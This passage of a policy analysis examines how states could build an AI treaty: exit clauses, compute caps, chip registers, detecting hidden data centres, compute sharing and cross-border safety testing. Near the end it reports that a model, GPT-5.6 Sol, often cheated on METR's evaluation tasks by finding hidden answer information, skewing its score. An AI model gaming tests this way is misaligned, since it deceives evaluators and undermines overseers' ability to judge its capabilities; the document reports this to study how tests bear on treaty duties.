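Congress has tried to take some of this power back. A law of December 2023 forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No president has tested it, but a similar law didn't stop the first Trump administration from leaving the Open Skies Treaty, on surveillance flights. That law required 120 days' notice to Congress before an exit. In 2020 the administration gave notice to the other parties without waiting, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. Congress could attach a similar restriction to an AI treaty, which would at least make a sudden exit more embarrassing, but other governments would be unwise to rely on it.

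Many American commitments never reach the Senate. The president can conclude an executive agreement alone, and a successor can generally end it alone. The Iran deal was even easier to leave because the United States regarded it as political commitments, so President Trump could abandon it by announcement. An AI agreement with China would be much quicker to conclude in one of these forms, since no president could easily find 67 Senate votes for a treaty, but China would have to assume that the agreement might not outlast the president who made it.

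Helfer notes that some legislatures have also passed laws requiring or pressing the government to leave a treaty. In 1986, for example, Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and ordered the State Department to end an air services agreement with South Africa.

In Britain, ministers make treaties and can normally leave them without a vote in Parliament. But in 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that ministers needed an act of Parliament to leave the European Union, because membership was a source of law and individual rights within Britain. Parliament can't bind its successors, so a later Parliament can repeal any act by a simple majority. If Britain joined a treaty capping training compute and banned larger runs by statute, a later Parliament could lift the ban without leaving the treaty. Britain would then be in breach of international law, but British companies could start larger runs.

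China's constitution gives the power to ratify and end important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. In practice, the Communist Party's leadership decides. It can change its mind without a public vote, though it also doesn't face an election that might bring in a government hostile to the treaty.

### Exits in 2025 and 2026

President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The organisation's constitution has no exit clause, but in 1948 Congress had made membership conditional on a right to leave with one year's notice, after paying the current year's dues. The United States left on 22 January 2026 with some of its dues unpaid. Five days later it left the Paris Agreement for the second time, again after a year's notice. The first exit took the Trump administration more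 than three years, from June 2017 to November 2020, and President Biden rejoined within months. The long wait had kept the United States formally in the agreement but had not made the administration support its aims.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the convention banning anti-personnel landmines between December 2025 and February 2026, after the required six months' notice. All five are democracies that generally take international law seriously, and their parliaments voted for the exits by large majorities. They also all border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The exits support Finke's view that members are most likely to leave because of a state outside the treaty. They also suggest that requiring a parliamentary vote won't keep a country in a treaty that its voters consider dangerous.

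In each of these cases the government waited for its notice period to end. Ukraine could not do this, because withdrawal from the landmine convention can't take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention instead, which the text does not provide for. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar wartime rule. If an AI treaty copied it, a country at war would be unable to leave just when it most feared falling behind, and would probably suspend the treaty as Ukraine did.

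### The price of an easy exit

States include exit clauses in agreements to help persuade other states to join. Helfer describes these clauses as a way of managing risk, since no government knows how an agreement will turn out. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that the right to leave insures a state against changes in the world and against other members leaving, so governments worried about these risks are more willing to sign. The paper credits Koremenos and Nau with the point that a long notice period protects a state from other members' sudden opportunism.

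The same right to leave makes the promise less valuable to other members. If Northland can leave in four months, Southland can't plan on a five-year halt and may keep a team ready to resume development. A two-year notice period would reassure Southland more, but Northland might not agree to it. In an environmental treaty, looser terms can be worth accepting if they bring in another fifty members. An AI agreement depends so heavily on the United States and China that more members can't make up for either of them leaving.

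A rising state may also want different terms from a leading one. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) analyses what others concede to bring a rising state into an agreement, and finds that multilateral agreements are more likely than bilateral ones to be easy to leave. China might ask for an easy exit because it expects to be stronger in five years and could then demand better terms. The United States, if it also expected China to grow stronger, would want to make leaving difficult.

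Different duties could also end at different times. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, continues to cover existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves, according to Huikuri. An AI treaty could release a state from the cap after four months but require it to admit inspectors to its data centres for another two years. The other parties would then know what the state was training and could decide how worried to be. A state that left in order to race might expel the inspectors anyway, but that would itself be a warning. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002, ten days before it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

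## Whether compute can be capped, counted and shared

Inspectors who stay in a country after it leaves a treaty are only useful if they can tell what its chips are doing.

A treaty might require a state to keep its developers under a compute cap, report its chips and large training runs, or give other countries access to computing power. A government can secretly exceed a cap or leave a data centre out of a report, so the other parties have to look for evidence. A broken promise to share is much easier to spot, because the country expecting the chips will notice if they don't arrive.

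### How high should a cap be?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most AI developers use.) Four of the proposals, all from 2025, set a cap: the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

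| Proposal | Largest training run allowed (FLOP) | Fastest cluster allowed (FLOP per second) | Monitoring or licensing starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | None given | 10²² FLOP, or sixteen H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ per second |

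GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have exceeded the two lower caps, while Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, would be within the two higher ones. If the largest training runs have kept doubling every 5.2 months since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, they now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any of the four caps would allow.

The caps differ by a factor of a thousand partly because they serve different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress well short of the danger and leave a margin for better algorithms. Miotti and Aguirre would license developers from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards, so a regulator could refuse a worrying training run long before it reached the cap. But much of the difference comes from guesswork. The draft treaty that Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil in 2023 had a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, a millionth of the cap he proposed two years later.

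Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals have the same cap, but Miotti's limit on speed would slow developers much more. At Miotti's limit of 10¹⁹ operations per second, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. At Aguirre's limit, it would need about four months.

### Registering chips

Governments have already tried reporting duties at home. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required American developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The EU's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. Both rules rely on developers to report honestly, but inspectors could check those reports against an independent count of chips.

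In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a register that gives every advanced chip a unique identity and records each transfer from the factory to the scrapyard. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each owner would be responsible for its chips until it passed them on. If a dealer reported selling a thousand chips to a data centre that had never received them, the dealer would have to explain where they went. Random audits would make this kind of fraud riskier.

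Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the answer, since no signal travels faster than light. Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late. He seems to have the unit wrong, because 8,000 kilometres of optical fibre each way would add about 80 milliseconds. The longer delay strengthens his case because it is easier to measure.

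A register would work well for new chips because so few companies make them. According to Belfield, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track production today, and governments could halt it at any factory that refused to cooperate. No treaty requires either measure, and the register would not cover chips that China makes for itself if China stayed out.

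The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger gap. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. A million chips in one place could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, but they would need roughly a gigawatt of electricity, which is hard to hide.

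### Looking for hidden data centres

Suppose Southland trains a model on chips it has kept off the register. The table shows how long training would take to reach each cap if each chip matches an H100 and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, the speed assumed earlier for Northland's chips.

| Hidden chips | Power | Cooling | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
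|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large industrial plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Satellites can find the larger data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but has cooling equipment usually found at much bigger buildings. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like what hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

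Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 chips. They rely on a single analysis, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, and satellites can be used without a government's permission. But the 10-megawatt figure applies to sites whose owners aren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

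Electricity records provide a second check. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could also come from an aluminium smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has identified. At a tenth of a megawatt, a data centre's load looks like that of any one of millions of ordinary business customers. Utilities could supply these records today, but a government that was cheating would be unlikely to request them, and a data centre's owner could generate its own power.

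Inspectors who already suspected an underground site could confirm their suspicion by placing sensors nearby to detect vibrations from its cooling pumps, but they could not search a whole country this way.

According to the table, Southland would gain little by hiding 10,000 chips to exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, since the run would take eight years. It could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month with 1,000 chips in a building that looked like a hotel. That does not necessarily count against low caps, because the resulting model would have used about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute and could break the rule without being dangerous. Inspectors mainly need to find clusters large enough to train a dangerous model, and that size doesn't depend on the cap.

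### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the owner is using them for. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which every chip sits in a monitored building with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and instruments outside the chips measure power use and network traffic. These measurements could reveal that a cluster is training a model when its owner claims it is answering customers' questions.

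Inspectors can also check declared training runs afterwards. The developer saves copies of the half-trained model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The inspectors choose some of the stretches of training between copies, repeat the calculations, and see whether they get the same result. If a developer faked 10 out of 100 stretches, repeating 5 at random would expose it 42% of the time, and repeating 20 would expose it 90% of the time. This catches false statements about declared runs, but not undeclared runs. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

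The verification methods are not ready. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) wrote that nobody knew how well checks built into the hardware would stand up to a well-funded adversary. Two years later, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues still listed verification among the technologies the US government should help develop.

Inspectors already have one crude method that works, the forced switch-off in Scher and colleagues' draft. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on it as a last resort, and it should work at any site inspectors can enter. It would also shut down any hospital service or online shop using the same chips, so a government would resist it unless the evidence was strong. Better monitoring would mainly let permitted work continue and keep companies' secrets safer, which might persuade more governments to sign.

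### How a cap ages

If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time until a tenth of the compute is enough is

ln 10 / ln *g* years.

If the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do what used to take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. At a factor of six, it would take about 1.3 years.

Published estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the need for compute vary a lot. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models it halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over that interval, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, so after 1.4 to 3.9 years a developer could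 achieve under a fixed cap what once took ten times as much compute. An annual factor of six is slightly above that range.

The parties can lower the cap as algorithms improve, if their voting rules let them, but they also have to find ever smaller clusters. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. If algorithmic progress cuts that by a factor of three each year, the model would take 10²⁴ FLOP in 6.3 years, or in under four years if the factor is six. Southland could then train it in a month on the 1,000 chips in the building that looks like a hotel. With newer chips, the building could be even smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before any other part of verification.

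Because better algorithms make a compute cap less effective over time, Scher and colleagues' draft also restricts research on such algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check a ban on this research. It cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two recent language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, too little for any known method to detect reliably.

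However, people in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones. The gains from some of the most valuable innovations also vary with scale. Researchers limited to small clusters might not find out which of their ideas help at large scale, so a cap might stay effective for longer than past trends suggest.

Scher lists 28 ways to detect or prevent forbidden research, including automated reviews of companies' code, auditors inside companies, sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers. The US financial regulator already offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a big assumption, a cut to 10% would stretch the 2.1 years to 21. But AI systems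 may soon do much of this research themselves, and some of them could run on ordinary computers that nobody would be monitoring.

### Who gets the chips?

The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). GeekWire (2026) reported that researchers and developers in Africa who want to train models on local languages have fewer than 1,000 GPUs between them.

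At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Xinhua reported that governments, businesses and philanthropies would pay for them. The summit's call to action urged more investment but put no duty on any particular country. Guterres has also proposed a global fund to build countries' AI capacity. Such a fund could help an existing UN-supported network, which has 27 training and research centres according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

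A basic pool would not be expensive. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, 1,000 of them would cost around $31 million, plus buildings and electricity. These chips would at least double the number of GPUs that GeekWire reports for African researchers. They could also train a model past Scher and colleagues' cap in a month, so even a modest regional pool would need inspectors under their agreement.

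Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export advanced chips in large numbers only to states that accept inspection and meet the safety standards of a new international AI agency. The condition copies a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear exports only to countries under international safeguards. Members would start with the register, then audit suppliers, later require security features on the chips themselves, and finally withhold chips from states outside the system.

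The threat to withhold chips has some force because stockpiled chips become outdated. A country that buys 100,000 chips and then breaks the rules will fall behind within a few years as others buy newer ones. The agreement also needs few members at first, since the companies that matter to the chip supply are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield expects objections that the agreement would divide countries into those that may have advanced AI and those that may not, encourage smuggling, and antagonise China. He replies that American export controls already do all of this without offering excluded countries a way to end their exclusion. That was a fair reply in 2024, but the United States now allows the sale of some advanced chips to China under licence.

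For buyers, the main attraction of a treaty might be predictability. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted all countries into three groups for chip purchases. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A treaty would make such reversals harder. But the Secure Chips Agreement only permits sales, so a country that met every standard but couldn't afford chips would still get none.

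O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, would require members to regulate their own frontier developers and keep dangerous AI from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would also have to share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of existing models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for local staff, and cash. O'Keefe doesn't say how much any state would owe. He finds it understandable that some people in the Global South feel earlier programmes of this kind, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's, have fallen short.

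He also warns that a country might accept shared chips, then leave the agreement and keep the chips. Something similar happened under Atoms for Peace. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes, but India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Access to a model that runs in someone else's data centre carries less risk because the owner can cut it off, but that also makes it worth less to the recipient.

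### Sharing oil in an emergency

States have promised before to share a scarce resource in a crisis. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, a group of industrialised countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and signed the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*. If the group's oil supply falls by 7%, every member has to cut consumption, and those with more oil than a formula allots them have to supply the others. Once the agency's staff find that the shortage has occurred, these measures begin unless a special majority of members votes against them, so no single government can block them.

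The treaty is still in force, but members had never used the compulsory sharing system before 2026. Sweden asked the IEA to activate it for Sweden in 1979, during the Iranian revolution, without success. The worldwide shortage that year was around 4%, below the trigger, yet the price of oil more than doubled. The drafters had based the trigger on lost supply, but most of the damage came through higher prices.

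Another duty in the same treaty has proved more useful. Each member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, according to IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. War broke out in the Middle East on 28 February 2026 and disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. On 11 March the 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest release so far, according to the IEA. Members and their industries were holding 1.8 billion barrels, according to ENA's *All 32 IEA Member Countries Agree to Release Oil Reserve* (2026), so the release was about 22% of their stocks.

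Governments released the oil onto the open market instead of allocating it to particular members under the formula. IEA (2026) reported that each government submitted its own plan, and that members in Asia and Oceania could start at once while those in Europe and the Americas began at the end of March. This was the sixth such release since 1974. Governments evidently find it easier to release oil together than to give it to a particular member, but they could do so only because they had spent decades building up stocks.

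A compute treaty could adapt the duty to hold stocks. Chips go out of date in storage, so each state might instead require its large data centres to keep 5% of their work interruptible. If an earthquake or cyberattack shut down data centres that hospitals in several countries relied on, other members could pause their interruptible work and take over the hospitals' computing within hours, without shipping anything.

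The 7% trigger would be harder to copy because computing capacity grows so fast. If a country's capacity doubles in a year and it then loses 30%, it still has 40% more than it started with. Measured against the previous year, there is no shortage, even though every business that relied on the new capacity is in trouble.

### Sharing vaccines in a pandemic

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, which its member states adopted in May 2025, relies on a share of production instead of a stockpile. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests available to the organisation as they produce them. They would donate at least half of that (10% of production), and the organisation could buy the rest at affordable prices.

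This design avoids some of the problems with oil sharing. The organisation's director-general declares the emergency, and nobody has to work out which country has a surplus. In return, the same system would give manufacturers access to samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. Poorer countries can often supply these, which gave them bargaining power. Countries without AI chips have less to offer, although some have cheap electricity or minerals that chipmakers need.

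The agreement leaves the details to an annex, which governments planned to finish by May 2026. States can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after sixty of them ratify it. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it had entered into force. Even if it does, each manufacturer's duty to supply vaccines would come from a contract with the organisation, so a company that never signed one would owe nothing. The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, pulled out of the negotiations in January 2025.

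The Covid pandemic showed why poorer countries wanted more than voluntary help. COVAX, the international programme that bought vaccines for them, relied heavily on a manufacturer in India. When infections surged there in March 2021, the Indian government restricted exports, and COVAX fell far behind schedule. A government facing an emergency at home will be tempted to keep whatever is on its territory, and that would include the computing power in its data centres.

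Compute also differs from vaccines in that a recipient can use it against the giver. If a cloud company with a million H100s gave up 20% of them, the recipients could use those 200,000 chips to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks. The company could instead keep the chips and run only approved models on them for other countries, but those countries would then depend on the company's government not to cut off access, as India did with vaccine exports.

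One of Belfield's ideas might help. Manufacturers can limit how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which makes it hard to combine thousands of them for a large training run but leaves them useful for running smaller models. A regional pool in Barbados could consist of these chips. They would remain in Barbados even if the donor changed its mind, and the donor would have less reason to worry about how Barbados used them.

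## Whether states can owe each other safety tests

Inspectors can work out how large a model a developer could train by counting its chips, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether it is dangerous. States could promise each other such tests in several ways, some of which would burden them very little.

Suppose Northland's leading company finishes a model in 2030. The table lists the duties Northland might owe Southland, from lightest to heaviest, and shows how far any state had gone by early December 2026.

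| Duty | What Northland would have to do | What states have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Make the company test the model | EU law requires tests of the most capable models sold there; elsewhere most promises are voluntary |
| Use common methods | Follow an agreed procedure | An international network has published voluntary guidance |
| Share results | Send Southland the scores | Signatories of the Paris Call promised to publish non-sensitive results |
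| Admit foreign testers | Let Southland's experts examine the model | A few institutes have tested models together; EU law lets the European Commission send its own experts |
| Stop after a failed test | Halt training or keep the model off the market | EU law lets the Commission block sales in the EU, but not training |

A test might delay the company by a few weeks. Sharing the results would also show Southland what its rival can do, and foreign testers might learn how the company did it. A halt could end Northland's lead. Scholefield and colleagues propose audits that would combine tests with a duty to stop. Outside the EU, no two states have accepted that combination by treaty.

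### The European Commission's powers

EU members owe these duties to one another, since the AI Act applies in all 27 countries and the EU's Court of Justice can fine a government that disregards EU law. Accepting the duties was also less risky for them than it would be for the United States or China, because few frontier developers are European.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU's AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission gained the power to enforce such duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

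Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can also test a model itself if a company's answers leave it unclear whether the company is obeying the law, or to investigate a risk that affects the whole EU. Detailed rules followed in July in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and everything else the company's employees can access. It can make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see what the testers tried. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in the previous year. This makes the tests more independent, but may rule out some experienced testers who already work under contract with developers.

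If a test raises serious concern, the European Commission can ask the company under *Article 93* to reduce the risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. In an urgent case, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law.

American companies that sell in Europe therefore already have to admit foreign testers, although their government never agreed to this by treaty. But the Commission can't stop them from training a model in Texas or selling it in Japan. If Northland's company thought its next model would win the race, it could give up its European customers.

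Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers also dispute how early in a model's development the Act applies. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the Commission will not apply the rules while a company is still testing a model, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. If the Commission uses its powers this way, it will do little about models that companies keep for their own research, which may be the most dangerous kind.

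The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen told ECO that the first step is always a request for information, so the powers to test and ban models were still largely untried.

### Joint tests by the institutes

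Outside the EU, governments cooperate on testing without any obligation to each other. In November 2024 their AI security institutes and similar bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Late in 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not among its members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

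The network began with an easy case, because Meta had already published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and nobody had to reveal a secret. American, British and Singaporean teams tested the model in October and November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how the teams met every week and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long the answers could be. They used standard question sets on school mathematics, reading and general knowledge, none of which measure danger. The exercise was useful because choices about how to run a test can change a score, and governments comparing scores need to know about them.

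Later exercises came closer to real risks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) reports that members checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. It does not list the United States among the participants. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another exercise, on AI agents, that covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

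UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice. It covers how to choose a test, how to keep scores comparable and how to get the best performance out of a model. The last is very important for a treaty, because a tester who doesn't try hard will find few dangers. The guidance is voluntary, but negotiators could make parts of it a duty.

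The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. This is close to a state admitting foreign testers, but it depended on two friendly governments and a willing company.

The United States and China are much further from this. The Straits Times reported that Bessent expects them to exchange practices for testing models before release, but that would not require either country to use the other's methods or disclose its test results. The exchange would still be a sensible start, since the two governments can hardly argue about a result without knowing how the other side tests.

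### Certifying states instead of companies

Northland might accept a duty to test but refuse to give foreigners access to its best model. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest a way around this, an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. Each state's own regulator would license and inspect its developers, and the organisation would check that the state's laws meet a common standard and that the regulator enforces them. Certified states would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips.

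In one version of the standard, a state would have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. (Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas this standard would only require checks on them.) Before training such a model, a company would tell the regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The company or an outside tester would then assess the risks. Small states could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them.

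The arrangement protects secrets fairly well, because only Northland's company and regulator have access to the model. But Southland would depend on that regulator, just as it would depend on Northland's institute under the conditional treaty. Auditors might discover a year later that the regulator had ignored violations. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so Northland could move the project to its defence ministry.

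#### Airlines and banks

Trager and colleagues base part of their proposal on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ban airlines from flying, but its member states can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own checks of whether governments meet the UN agency's standards, and can keep a country's airlines out if their government fails to meet them. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and recovered its rating in September 2023.

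The rules against money laundering work in a similar way. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations and assesses whether countries follow them in practice as well as on paper. It puts those with serious failings on a "grey" or "black" list, which can make banks elsewhere more wary of doing business there. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

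The proposed AI version would make the trade ban a condition of certification, which is meant to make the agreement harder to ignore. Governments are usually reluctant to impose sanctions because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this rule, a member that kept trading with an uncertified state could lose its own certificate.

Bans like these might break trade law. The World Trade Organization would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. Trager and colleagues think a ban based on an agreed international standard would probably be allowed if it reduced the danger.

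#### Would it work against a leader?

The FATF has been gentler with the United States than with weaker countries. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible grade for rules on finding out who really owns a company, but put it on neither the grey list nor the black list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from that requirement. A small country that made the same exemption might have worried about losing access to foreign banks.

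In AI the leader's position could be even stronger. Suppose the EU, Japan and Canada started the organisation and the United States declined to join. Members would have to give up American models and any goods that companies had developed with them. A German carmaker that wrote its software with an American model could no longer sell the car in Japan. Customs officers couldn't tell by looking at the car how its software was written, and both countries would be hurting their own industries. The United States would probably also retaliate, as it threatened to do against supporters of the shipping charge.

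Lost sales may also be too small a penalty. If Northland's companies earned $40 billion a year from member countries, it would take 25 years of lost sales to equal $1 trillion, which is less than some governments might expect to gain from winning the race. (Both figures are invented.)

Foreign regulators have nevertheless forced a leading power to act. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU followed the next day. The US regulator, the FAA, had certified the plane and at first defended it, but grounded it on 13 March. The European regulator then carried out its own review and let the plane fly again two months after the FAA did.

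But this happened after two disasters, and airlines had other aircraft to fly. A ban on one unsafe American model might work the same way if customers could switch to another, but a ban on all American AI would be far harder to keep up.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think that a few major players could start the scheme, and that it would work best if these included the United States and China, because the threat of exclusion would then put strong pressure on everyone else. But the full report says that powerful states have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear weapons, and that the stronger version of the agreement could collapse if a few key markets left.

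### Can a test result carry a legal duty?

Certification leaves open what a model has to do to pass. A treaty could require a certain score, but even careful testers can't always produce one. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run.

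GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, for example by finding hidden information about the answers instead of solving the task. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The test result depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts (METR, 2026).

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
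| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The top of the second range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Suppose a treaty required states to halt any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Northland would argue for the usual rule, under which the model passes, and Southland for one of the other two, under which it fails. Even under the usual rule, the model's true time horizon could easily be above 24 hours.

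The parties could choose a scoring rule in advance, but they might regret their choice. Suppose a model honestly solves 40 of 100 tasks, cheats on 30 and fails the rest. If cheating counts as failure, it scores 40%. Its developer then trains it not to cheat, and it honestly solves half of the tasks it used to cheat on, so its score rises to 55%. A treaty that halts models scoring above 50% would halt the retrained model but not the original. If cheating counts as success, the treaty could halt a model that is good at finding loopholes in tests and not much else, though that skill might also be a reason to worry.

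METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A nonprofit can reasonably make such a judgement, but Southland would be unlikely to accept one based partly on figures from Northland's leading company.

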